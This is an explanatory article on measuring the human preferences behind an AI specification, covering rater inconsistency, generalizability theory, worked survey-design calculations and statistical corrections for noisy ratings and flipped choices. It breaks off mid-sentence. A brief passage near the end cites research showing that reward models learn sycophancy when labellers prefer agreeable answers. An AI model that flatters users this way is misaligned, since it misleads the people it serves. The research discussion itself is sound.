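For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the flagged pairs to 44 with the same prompt, response and model, and sorted them into four types. The scores within each pair differed by 35 points on average.

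| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no opinion to report) | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference (an opinion built on the spot) | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or inattention) | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 91 and 50 |
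| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

The researchers inferred these types from the content without knowing what the annotators were thinking. They called all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about them. All 44 cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the percentages do not measure how common each type is among all ratings. Non-attitudes about greetings would do little harm to a specification. Inconsistent answers about contested topics matter more, but only four of the cases concerned ethical or political questions.

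The 13-point gap in harm ratings between more and less consistent annotators, and the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped, do not come from repeated items at all. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings.

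A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers counted annotators with below-median ratios as the more consistent half. But an annotator who distinguishes mild from serious requests on the same theme would also have a high ratio. The gap between the two halves may therefore partly reflect how strict annotators are and how finely they distinguish requests, rather than how reliable they are.

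The same doubt applies to the flipped verdicts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Their detailed results list 17 prompts whose verdict changed when they kept only the more consistent annotators, and 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. The choice of annotators clearly matters for borderline prompts, but 18.6% is not the share of labels that noise has made wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves reward models.

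However the ratio is interpreted, age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who answered inconsistently, so a developer could not have used them to screen out those annotators in advance.

### Why an answer changes

A changed answer has several possible explanations, and they call for different changes to the specification.

| Explanation | Typical sign | What to do about the specification |
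|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Answers scatter widely and do not fit the person's other answers | Set no target from these answers |
| Opinion built on the spot | Answers depend on the wording or the comparison | Ask in conditions close to real use, and count differences between wordings as uncertainty |
| Inattention | Errors on easy items and attention checks | Discard the answers or give them less weight |
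| Real change of mind | The new answer lasts | Update the target |

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers can bias an average. Suppose a fifth of the users in the medical example have no opinion and pick numbers at random, which average 50. If the overall average is 60, the users who do have an opinion want 62.5 on average. Offering a "no opinion" option would remove some of this error, but surveying more people would not.

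Constructed preferences are harder to handle, because the person does care about the issue but has no ready-made answer. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged one case at a time, they considered it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw both cases together, the order reversed. A test-retest check that always used the same format could show high reliability without revealing the reversal. In the medical example, users might ask for one level of caution in the abstract and another after reading an actual answer about painkillers. The developer has to decide which preference the specification should follow, and the second is based on something closer to what users will experience.

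Inattention is easy to confuse with difficulty. Response times help to distinguish them, as in the kidney study, and reading behaviour may too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A developer who discarded every slow or hesitant answer would lose people who took the question seriously.

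People may also change their answers because they are indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose differently each time without being inconsistent. If the question were about an assistant's tone, indifference would be a reason to permit both options. But the choice of who gets a kidney still matters to the patients, even when the person choosing is indifferent.

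### Telling drift from unreliability

Asking twice is not enough to distinguish a change of mind from random inconsistency. Suppose we ask two users for their preferred caution level six times. One answers 40, 45, 40, 70, 75, 70, and the other 40, 70, 45, 75, 40, 70. Both gave the same numbers, but the first user seems to have changed their mind after the third survey, while the second wavered throughout. The first user's target is now about 72, the average of their last three answers, and the second user's is about 57, the average of all six, and very uncertain.

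With at least three surveys, a developer can make the same distinction for a whole panel. If answers are merely unreliable, the correlation between two occasions should be the same however far apart they are. If views drift, it should fall as the gap grows. Survey statisticians use a simple model in which

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and so on. Each correlation is the reliability multiplied by the correlation between people's true views on the two dates. The formula works because the drift between the first and third surveys combines the drift over the two shorter intervals, and so cancels out. It assumes that errors are independent and that the question is equally reliable each time. Applying it to the value target of an AI specification would be new.

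| r₁₂ and r₂₃ | r₁₃ | Reliability | Correlation of true views over one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In both illustrative cases, a developer with only two surveys would see a correlation of 0.60. In the top row, people's views are stable, so a better questionnaire or more answers per person would help. In the bottom row, the questionnaire is better than it looked, but people's views are changing, so the developer needs to survey them more often. With 100 users, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so reliably telling the two cases apart would take several hundred users.

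Over a week or two, unreliability seems to be a larger problem than real changes of mind. In the dilemma study, people who changed a rating between the first two waves had about three times the odds of changing it again by the third. That would be surprising if most of them had reconsidered and settled on a new view. Only 16% said reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas.

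Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time. Models trained on different sessions agreed slightly less as the gap between the sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests a small amount of drift. The study lasted at most two weeks, so it cannot show how far views move in a year.

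Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many annotators' judgments in the same direction. They have no data showing that this happens, but a developer can guard against it by spreading each wave over several days and different working conditions, and checking whether the average answer changes with the day or the conditions.

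Even when a person's answers change lastingly, the later ones may not be better. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. In the medical survey, the developer could show both answers to users whose answers moved by more than 20 points, and ask which one they stand by and why.

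## Separate the sources of error and plan the survey

A user who wants a caution level of 40 for one medical question may want 70 for another, and may answer both differently next week. The survey average therefore depends on which people the developer asks, which questions they see and when they answer. Asking everyone twice shows that answers vary, but not whether the developer should pay for more people, questions or days.

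Researchers can use generalizability theory to answer that question. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it in the 1960s and early 1970s for educational and psychological tests. Researchers use it to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, then to predict how precise a planned measurement would be. Using it to plan a survey for an AI specification is new and not established practice.

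### Objects, facets and designs

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses the example of a hypothetical investigator who wants to measure how well students write. The students, whose scores she wants to know, are the objects of measurement. The essay prompts and the raters are facets, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different. She has to decide which other prompts and raters she would have accepted. If she would accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, her results may be of little use to someone who plans to use high school teachers.

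In the medical example, suppose the developer now shows users specific borderline questions, such as the one about combining painkillers, and asks how cautious the answer to each should be. The prompts and occasions are facets. If the value target is the population average, the users are a facet too, because the developer averages over them and would have accepted a different random sample.

In a crossed design, every user rates every prompt on every occasion. In a nested design, some conditions occur only within others, such as when each day has its own prompts. Nesting saves effort but mixes sources of error. If Monday's prompts get higher ratings than Tuesday's, the cause could be the prompts or the day. Brennan recommends a crossed design for the first study because researchers can use its results to plan either kind of survey later.

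A facet is random if its conditions stand in for a larger set, and fixed if the developer cares only about the conditions in the study. For example, a set of 20 prompts is a random facet if the specification has to cover borderline medical questions in general, but it would be fixed if the assistant only ever had to answer those 20. At least one facet has to be random, since otherwise every repetition would use the same conditions and the error would be zero by definition, and Brennan remarks that no measurement procedure is that precise.

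### Estimating the variance components

The theory treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + person + prompt + occasion + person×prompt + person×occasion + prompt×occasion + residual.

Each term after the overall average has a variance, called a variance component, and these add up to the total variance of the ratings. The numbers below are illustrative. They come from questions about specific prompts, so they need not match those from the earlier survey, which asked one general question.

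| Component | Variance | Meaning in the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 150 | Some users want more caution than others on the whole |
| Prompts | 60 | Some prompts call for more caution in most users' view |
| Occasions | 4 | Users as a group want more caution on some days |
| Person×prompt | 120 | Users disagree about which prompts need more caution |
| Person×occasion | 30 | One user's general level changes from day to day |
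| Prompt×occasion | 0 | The average for one prompt changes from day to day, relative to the other prompts |
| Residual | 136 | Everything else, including careless answers |

The total variance is 500, so single ratings have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Lasting differences in how much caution people want make up only 30% of the variance.

A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the components from a pilot. The usual method is analysis of variance, which calculates a "mean square" for each row of the table. A mean square measures how much the averages differ, but it mixes several components. Users' averages differ partly because users want different things and partly because of their reactions to these particular prompts and days. Subtracting the other mean squares removes the unwanted parts:

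persons component = [MS(persons) − MS(person×prompt) − MS(person×occasion) + MS(residual)] / (number of prompts × number of occasions).

The formula adds the residual back because both subtracted terms contain it, and it would otherwise be subtracted once too often. In a pilot with 50 users, 20 prompts and 2 occasions, the mean squares that match the table are 6,976, 376, 736 and 136. The formula gives (6,976 − 376 − 736 + 136) / 40 = 150.

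*Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) provides code for this analysis in the free statistical language R, including a design with persons, items and occasions like this one. The code fits a mixed model, which can also handle missing ratings.

The pilot needs to survey each user on at least two occasions. With only one, a user who generally wants a lot of caution looks the same as a user who happened to want it that day.

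### Predicting the precision of a survey

A decision study, or D-study, is a calculation and needs no new data. To predict the variance of the population average, the developer divides each component by the number of conditions that the survey averages over, then adds up the results. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the formula for one facet. With prompts and occasions as two facets it becomes

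variance of the average = 150/P + 60/Q + 4/D + 120/(P×Q) + 30/(P×D) + 0/(Q×D) + 136/(P×Q×D),

where P is the number of people, Q the number of prompts and D the number of occasions. With 50 people, 20 prompts and one occasion, the terms are 3, 3, 4, 0.12, 0.6, 0 and 0.14. They add up to 10.86, and the standard uncertainty u is the square root of that, 3.29 points.

Recruiting 500 people instead of 50 reduces the first term from 3 to 0.3, but u falls only to 2.72. The prompts still contribute 3 and the single occasion 4, because all 500 people rated the same prompts on the same day. Even if the developer surveyed every user in the world, u would fall only to 2.65.

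The usual formula for the standard error would understate this uncertainty. If an analyst averaged each user's 20 ratings and divided the standard deviation of those averages by √500, the result would be about 0.6 points, less than a quarter of the true uncertainty. An unusual set of prompts or an unusual day affects everyone's ratings, so it doesn't show up in the differences between users.

| Survey | Total ratings | Variance | u |
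|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 20 prompts, 1 occasion | 1,000 | 10.86 | 3.29 |
| 500 people, 20 prompts, 1 occasion | 10,000 | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| The same 50 people and 20 prompts on 4 occasions | 4,000 | 7.30 | 2.70 |
| 200 people, 80 prompts, 4 occasions, fully crossed | 64,000 | 2.55 | 1.60 |
| Four separate surveys, each with 50 new people and 20 new prompts on a different occasion | 4,000 | 2.71 | 1.65 |

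Asking the same 50 people on four occasions is slightly more precise than asking 500 people once, and it takes fewer than half as many ratings. The fully crossed survey with 200 people is much more precise, but each person would have to give 320 ratings. Four separate small surveys are almost as precise with a sixteenth of the ratings, because their errors are independent and averaging them divides the variance of 10.86 by four. A sensible plan is therefore to run a crossed pilot to estimate the variance components, then a nested main survey that spreads the ratings over as many people, prompts and days as possible.

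The right number of prompts also depends on what the specification covers. If it covered only the 20 prompts surveyed, the prompt term of 3 would drop out and u for the first survey would be 2.80. That smaller error would apply only to those prompts, and it would be a mistake to report it for medical questions in general.

### When differences between people are the signal

For a population average, the persons component of 150 is a source of error. If the assistant should follow each user's own wish, that component is the variation the developer wants to measure. The developer then averages over one user's answers, and the calculation no longer includes the number of other people in the survey.

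The error then depends on how the developer will use the scores. Relative error matters for comparing users with each other, and absolute error for finding the level that a user wants. Suppose that the prompts in the survey happen to be unusually risky and that everyone asks for 5 points more caution than usual. The order of the users does not change, so the relative error is unaffected. But every user's level is 5 points too high, which counts as absolute error. For Q prompts and D occasions,

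relative error variance = 120/Q + 30/D + 136/(Q×D)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + 60/Q + 4/D + 0/(Q×D).

Each error has a matching coefficient between 0 and 1:

generalizability coefficient = persons component / (persons component + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = persons component / (persons component + absolute error variance).

If a user rates 20 prompts on one occasion, the relative error variance is 42.8 and the absolute error variance is 49.8, with corresponding coefficients of 0.78 and 0.75. The standard error of the user's own level is 7.1 points. Spreading the same 20 ratings over four days, with five different prompts each day, would reduce it to 4.9 points. A developer who knew the population average exactly and applied it to everyone would typically miss a user's own level by about 12 points, the square root of the between-user variance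 of 150.

Prompts can also be the objects of measurement. The developer may want to know which medical questions need the most caution, so it can set different levels for different types of question. The prompts component of 60 is then the signal. With 50 users and one occasion, the relative error variance is (120 + 136)/50, or about 5, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.92. The same survey therefore ranks the questions more reliably than it ranks the users.

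The coefficients are convenient for comparing designs, but the standard error is more useful for setting a tolerance because both are measured in points. The same increase in a coefficient also requires adding more items when the coefficient is already high. Brennan calculates that raising the generalizability coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

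### Why extra raters stop helping

Educational tests show the same pattern with real data. Brennan analyses a Californian science assessment in which students carried out five practical tasks, such as finding out why fish were dying in a lake, and three raters scored each task from 0 to 4. The raters hardly differed in strictness (a variance component of 0.003), but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. The student×task component was 0.493, compared with 0.298 for students themselves.

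With five tasks and one rater, the generalizability coefficient is 0.70. A second rater raises it to 0.72 and a third to 0.73. The gains are small because adding raters doesn't reduce the error that comes from which tasks a student happens to get. The traditional Spearman–Brown formula would predict 0.82 for two raters because it treats all error as a single quantity that shrinks with the number of scores. Ten tasks with one rater do reach 0.82, and they require only ten scores per student, compared with 15 for three raters on five tasks.

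A more recent study, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), compares human and AI raters on 120 essays by 30 American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, scored every essay from 0 to 6. The researchers gave the models the official scoring rules and sample essays with scores.

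They estimated the variance components for each group of raters and ran 16 D-studies, with one to four tasks of each type and one to four raters. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Going from one rater to two brought the largest gain, and a third added little. A single human rater would have needed at least four essays of each type from each student to reach 0.80, while two raters needed only two of each type.

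The variance components explain the gap between people and models. For the story tasks, the component combining student, task, rater and unexplained error was 0.068 for human raters and 0.311 for AI raters, so the models ranked students less consistently. However, the human raters differed more in strictness (0.091 against 0.036), which affects the dependability coefficient but not the generalizability coefficient. For two story tasks and two raters, the published components give a dependability coefficient of about 0.6 for both groups. The human advantage on these tasks is therefore mostly in ranking students, and a developer who needs an absolute level should not rely on the generalizability coefficient alone.

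The study also shows that agreement between raters can be misleading. The usual statistic is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same task, which treats the task as fixed. For the human raters it was 0.75 on stories and 0.85 on emails. When Song, Lee and Jiao treated the tasks as a random sample, the coefficients for one rater and one task fell to 0.57 and 0.54. Emails became the less reliable task because students' performance varied more from one email to the next than from one story to the next. Similarly, users might agree closely about one painkiller question without giving the developer a reliable idea of how much caution they want in general.

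Adding raters can even reduce reliability. For the emails, a panel of one human and two AI raters was less reliable than one human and one AI rater, because a simple average gave the noisier AI scores two-thirds of the weight. All these results come from only 30 students and two human raters, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the exact gap between people and AI may not hold today. The advice to add tasks before a third rater is better supported, since the Californian data lead to the same conclusion.

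### Why small pilots give poor estimates

A D-study is only as good as the variance components that go into it. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of research on the theory, call the estimation of these components its "Achilles heel". Drawing on Smith (1978), in *Sampling Errors of Variance Components in Small Sample Multifacet Generalizability Studies*, they give a formula for the uncertainty of an estimated component:

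variance of the estimate = (2/c²) × sum of (MS²/df).

The sum includes each mean square in the estimate, using its expected value, and c is the divisor in the estimate (40 for persons in the pilot above). For a single facet, the degrees of freedom, df, are the number of conditions minus one, so two occasions give only one.

For the pilot with 50 users, 20 prompts and 2 occasions, the formula gives standard errors of 35 for the persons component of 150, 21 for the prompts component of 60, and 6.7 for the occasions component of 4. The pilot therefore gives almost no information about how much the average changes from day to day, although the occasion contributes more than any other source to the uncertainty of the 50-person survey. If the true occasions component were 0, u for that survey would be 2.62 instead of 3.29, and if it were 10, u would be 4.11.

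About three in ten such pilots would produce a negative estimate of the variance for occasions, though a variance can't be negative. Replacing the negative estimate with zero, the usual solution, biases the estimates and would lead a developer to conclude that one survey day was enough. Shavelson and Webb prefer Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values from the start.

Recruiting more users for the pilot would not solve the problem. With the same 2,000 ratings, the developer could instead ask the 50 users about 4 prompts on 10 occasions. This would reduce the standard error for occasions from 6.7 to 2.5 but raise the standard error for prompts from 21 to 51. A small pilot cannot measure every facet well, so the developer has to choose which facets matter most or pay for a larger pilot.

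*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data to show how wide the uncertainty can be. With 7,200 ratings from three simulated language models and four versions of the instructions, the estimated component for differences in severity between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Thousands of ratings do not narrow this interval much if they all come from three models. Kishore recommends using six to ten versions of the instructions and reporting intervals along with the estimates.

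The accuracy of these intervals also depends on how they are calculated. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, simulated 1,000 datasets for each type of data, each with 100 people and 20 items. The traditional formula, which assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, worked well when they did, but for yes-or-no answers it overstated the standard error of the items component by 129%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, was the only one of four methods that was accurate enough for every type of data, and only when the analyst resampled the right facet for each component. The bootstrap makes the uncertainty easier to estimate, but it cannot show how answers would differ on other days if the survey covered only two.

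A developer could therefore run the D-study several times with high and low values for the uncertain components, and choose a survey that is precise enough in every run. If no affordable survey is precise enough, the target may have to change.

### Limits of the theory

The model adds effects together, as *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes, but ratings on a limited scale may not follow this pattern. A user who wants a caution level of 95 for ordinary questions cannot ask for 20 points more when the question is dangerous. The missing points would appear in the model as an interaction between person and prompt, even if the user's views were regular. When many ratings are at the ends of the scale, Kishore advises checking the results against a model designed for ordered categories.

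The theory also uses a single residual for everyone, although the kidney experiments showed that some people are much more consistent than others. This average overstates the error for consistent users and understates it for the rest, so with personal targets some users would need far more questions than the D-study suggests.

A second assumption is that the conditions in the study are exchangeable with those the developer did not sample. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* points out that non-exchangeable conditions need separate G-studies. If the developer takes 20 prompts from a list of past complaints, the prompts component describes complaints, not ordinary medical questions. Questions about drug interactions and questions about sleep may also need separate targets, just as Song, Lee and Jiao treated stories and emails as two fixed types.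 Four survey days in one month cannot represent next year, when opinions may have changed.

The most serious limitation is bias that all the conditions share. If the opening story about the harmed patient adds 5 points to every rating, all seven variance components stay the same, and the D-study still gives a u of 1.60 for the largest survey.

Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulated ratings by making the language models, but not the human raters, reward long responses. The AI ratings, averaged over four versions of the instructions and three models, still had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between AI and human scores with the length of the response. It had also increased the apparent signal, because length made the responses look more different from one another.

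Real AI raters can share errors too. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 language models to rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of trained human observers, and often correlated negatively with how much the students later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the misalignment error. Combining the models' ratings made them match students' learning less well, because averaging removed the models' individual errors but kept the shared error. A developer who replaced some survey participants with AI raters would run the same risk.

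One partial remedy is to vary whatever might be causing the bias, so that it becomes a facet. The developer could write four versions of the questionnaire, with different openings and wordings, and give each to a random quarter of the users. Suppose the versions have a variance component of 9, which means their averages typically differ from the overall level by 3 points. With only one version, u for the 50-person survey would really be 4.46 instead of 3.29. Using all four would lower it to 3.62. This works only for biases that differ between versions. If all four make caution sound like good medicine, users will ask for too much of it in every version, and only evidence from outside the survey could reveal the error.

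## Correct learned preferences for noise in the ratings

A survey can estimate a level, such as the average caution that users want, but developers also use ratings to learn how people weigh one value against another. Random errors in the ratings make an average less certain without biasing it, but they can make a learned weight wrong even with unlimited data.

Statisticians use errors-in-variables models to account for measurement noise. These models are well established in fields such as epidemiology and astronomy, but applying them to the preference data behind an AI specification is new. Machine learning researchers have separately developed corrections for comparisons whose recorded choice is reversed.

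### Why noisy inputs shrink the weights

Suppose that users read answers to borderline medical questions and rate each one for how well it protects the patient and how good it is overall. The developer fits a straight line to learn how much protection matters:

overall rating = constant + b × protection + scatter.

Least squares, the usual method, estimates the slope as

slope = covariance of protection and overall rating / variance of protection.

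First, suppose that only the overall ratings contain random errors. These errors are unrelated to protection, so on average they leave the covariance unchanged. The points scatter more widely around the line and the developer needs more of them to find it, but the expected slope is still b. (Such noise also limits how closely any model can agree with the ratings, which is a separate problem.)

Now suppose that the protection ratings contain random errors too. Call the variance of the true values V and the variance of the errors E. The covariance is still b × V, because the errors are unrelated to the overall rating, but the variance of the observed input has grown to V + E. Therefore

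expected slope = b × V / (V + E).

The fraction V / (V + E) is the reliability ratio, the share of observed variance that is true variance. With a reliability ratio of 0.6, a true slope of 0.5 appears as 0.3. The errors spread the points sideways without moving them up or down, so the line through them is flatter, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives this result for astronomers and points out that a larger sample only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. An error a third as large as the true spread flattens the slope by 10%, and an error equal to the true spread halves it.

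More complex models have the same problem. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2026) trained a small neural network on 1,000 points from a straight line after adding noise to the inputs. The noise flattened the network's predictions by the same factor as those of ordinary regression, and penalising large weights during training made no difference.

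The flattened line is still the best straight line for predicting an overall rating from another, equally noisy protection rating, because a very high rating is probably high partly by chance. The developer needs a correction when the weight itself goes into the specification, or when the system's inputs will be more accurate than the survey's.

### Two values that people rate unequally well

Suppose users also rate how well each answer respects the patient's freedom to choose. They care equally about protection and freedom, so both true weights are 1, and the two values vary equally and independently across answers. But users find protection easier to judge, so their ratings have a reliability of 0.9 for protection and 0.5 for freedom.

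The fitted weights are then 0.9 for protection and 0.5 for freedom, so an assistant that followed them would give up as much as 1.8 points of freedom for one point of protection. A reader of the specification would conclude that users value protection more than freedom, when they only rate it more consistently.

If the two values are correlated, each estimated weight also depends on the measurement error in the other value. These illustrative results still use true weights of 1 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

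| True correlation between the values | Fitted weight on protection | Fitted weight on freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.37 | 0.35 | 3.9 |

When the correlation is positive, the well-measured value partly stands in for the badly measured one, so it takes on some of that value's weight and can end up with more than its own true weight. If users cared only about freedom and the correlation were 0.5, the model would give protection a weight of 0.25 and freedom only 0.44.

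Dividing each weight by its own reliability works only in the uncorrelated case. In general, the developer has to correct all the weights together:

true weights = (observed covariance matrix of the inputs − covariance matrix of their errors)⁻¹ × covariances of the inputs with the outcome.

### Ways to correct the weights

With a single input, the developer can divide the slope by the reliability ratio. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested this on synthetic data for 100,000 users, in which better AI performance on a user's usual tasks made that user more active. The true effect was 1, but the uncorrected estimate was 0.876 because past use is a noisy guide to what each user does with the AI. Dividing that estimate by 0.861, the average correlation between users' patterns in different periods, gives 1.017.

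The reliability ratio is also an estimate. In the medical example, the test-retest reliability of 0.75 had a 95% range from 0.65 to 0.82. If protection ratings had that reliability, a fitted slope of 0.30 would become 0.40 after correction, but anything from 0.37 to 0.46 would be plausible, before allowing for sampling error in the fitted slope.

Tribbia notes that division is exact only in linear models, and names regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation as more formal treatments. In regression calibration, the analyst replaces each noisy rating with its expected true value, which is the average rating plus the reliability times the rating's difference from that average, and then fits the usual model to the new values. This gives the same slope as division in a linear model, but it is an approximation in a nonlinear one and gets worse as the errors grow.

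In simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, the analyst makes the data noisier on purpose. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the reliability is 0.6, so the fitted slope is 0.60. Doubling the error variance reduces the slope to 0.43, and tripling it reduces it to 0.33. The analyst draws a curve through these three points and extends it back to zero error. The result depends on the type of curve. A quadratic gives 0.85, which is closer to the truth than 0.60 but still too low.

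A latent-variable model treats the true value behind each rating as unknown and estimates these values together with the weights. Ting's version for neural networks searches for true values that are close to the observed inputs and also allow the network to predict the outcomes well. The developer has to specify the size of the errors in the inputs and the outcomes, and the method works best when the input errors are less than about half the spread of the data. For preference data, the outcome error would have to include every unmodelled reason why people's overall ratings differ. If the developer sets it too low, the model attributes the extra scatter to errors in the inputs and makes the slope too steep.

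Developers who have two ratings of the same thing can avoid estimating the reliability separately. They use the second rating as an instrument:

slope = covariance of second rating and outcome / covariance of second rating and first rating.

If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the denominator is the true variance V. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made several related choices about risk or sharing money, and it used some of these choices as instruments for others. The corrected estimates were all larger than the uncorrected ones, as expected if noise attenuates estimates.

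| Correction | What the developer must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by reliability | The reliability ratio | Wrong for correlated inputs, approximate in curved models |
| Regression calibration | The reliability ratio and the average, or a sample with accurate values | Approximate in curved models |
| Simulation-extrapolation | The error variance | Depends on the curve used to extrapolate |
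| Latent-variable model | The error variances of inputs and outcomes | Corrects by the wrong amount if either is wrong |
| Instrument | A second rating with unrelated errors | Fails if both ratings share an error |

### When the errors are not random

All these corrections assume that the errors average zero and are unrelated to the item or the outcome. The damage comes from errors that depend on what is being rated, whereas a constant bias does little harm to a weight. If every user rates protection 5 points too high, the estimated level is off by 5 points but the slope stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about rewards, since adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

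For example, the same user may rate protection and overall quality in the same mood, so a generous mood raises both. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, the true variance is 60, the error variance is 40, and the errors in the two ratings have a covariance of 20. The fitted slope is then (0.5 × 60 + 20) / 100 = 0.5, which equals the true slope. Dividing by the reliability of 0.6 would wrongly raise it to 0.83. Collecting the two ratings from different people would prevent one person's mood from affecting both.

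Raters may also favour certain kinds of item, such as long answers, and a test-retest check will count that bias as reliable variance. In tests that isolated features such as length, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and it looked for the source in the models' training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that if labellers systematically prefer responses that agree with the user, the learned reward will reflect that preference even with unlimited comparisons.

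Some items are also harder to rate than others, so using the average reliability to correct every item overcorrects the easy ones and undercorrects the contested ones. Careless raters can err more in one direction than the other, as the lower harm ratings from inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms suggest.

More reliable ratings of a subset of items can correct a bias that statistics alone cannot. Suppose an AI rater gives 10,000 medical answers an average caution score of 66. On a random sample of 100 of those answers, the AI's scores average 67 and trusted human raters' scores average 61. The AI appears to score 6 points too high, so the corrected average is 60. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts to training language models.

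They show that the human sample limits the precision of any unbiased correction, however many AI labels there are. For an average, if AI and human ratings have a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives a minimum variance of 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance from the human ratings alone. Adding AI labels to the 100 human ratings can therefore give at most the precision of about 280 human ratings. Frankel and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less variance when the AI's bias is small. That can make sense in training, but a developer who did the same for a value target would have to include the remaining bias in the target's uncertainty. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it can't remove a bias that people share with the AI.

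### Flipped choices

When people choose between two responses, an error reverses the recorded preference. If a share p of users truly prefer A and each answer is the wrong way round with probability e, then

observed share = p(1 − 2e) + e,

and therefore

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this model of flipped labels and notes that e can be identified only below one half. Above that, a dataset with mostly reversed labels looks the same as one from people with the opposite preferences.

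In the larger kidney experiment, participants departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time on controversial pairs. If e is 0.14, an observed 60% implies a true share of 0.46 / 0.72, or about 64%. The correction also increases the sampling error. With 100 raters, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points, and the 95% range is 51% to 77%.

Answering at random has the same effect as flipping. If 28% of answers are coin tosses, half of those will be wrong, so e is again 0.14. Developers can estimate e by repeating questions, because two answers from the same person to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). When ten people repeated their comparisons in the small chatbot study, 32% of choices changed, which gives e = 0.20. This calculation assumes everyone has a definite preference and the same flip rate, so it counts indifference as error.

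Equal flip rates pull the observed share towards 50% without crossing it, so they cannot reverse a majority in a large sample, but unequal rates can. Suppose everyone who prefers A says so, but a quarter of those who prefer B choose A because it is longer. If 60% of raters choose A, only 47% actually prefer it.

If the errors favour whichever response comes first, the developer can randomise the order, which makes the flip rate equal for both responses. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a version of this for model training. Randomising the order does not help if people favour the longer response, because changing a response's position does not change its length.

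### What label noise does to a reward model

A Bradley–Terry reward model already allows for some inconsistency, since it predicts that people will choose inconsistently when two rewards are nearly equal. If people become less consistent in a way that fits the model, all the reward differences shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of responses and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that people label correctly 90% of the time, which falls to 75% when the reward difference is halved.

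Flips do more harm when they occur equally often on easy and hard pairs. The learned reward difference is the log odds of the observed share, so with e = 0.14 it changes as follows.

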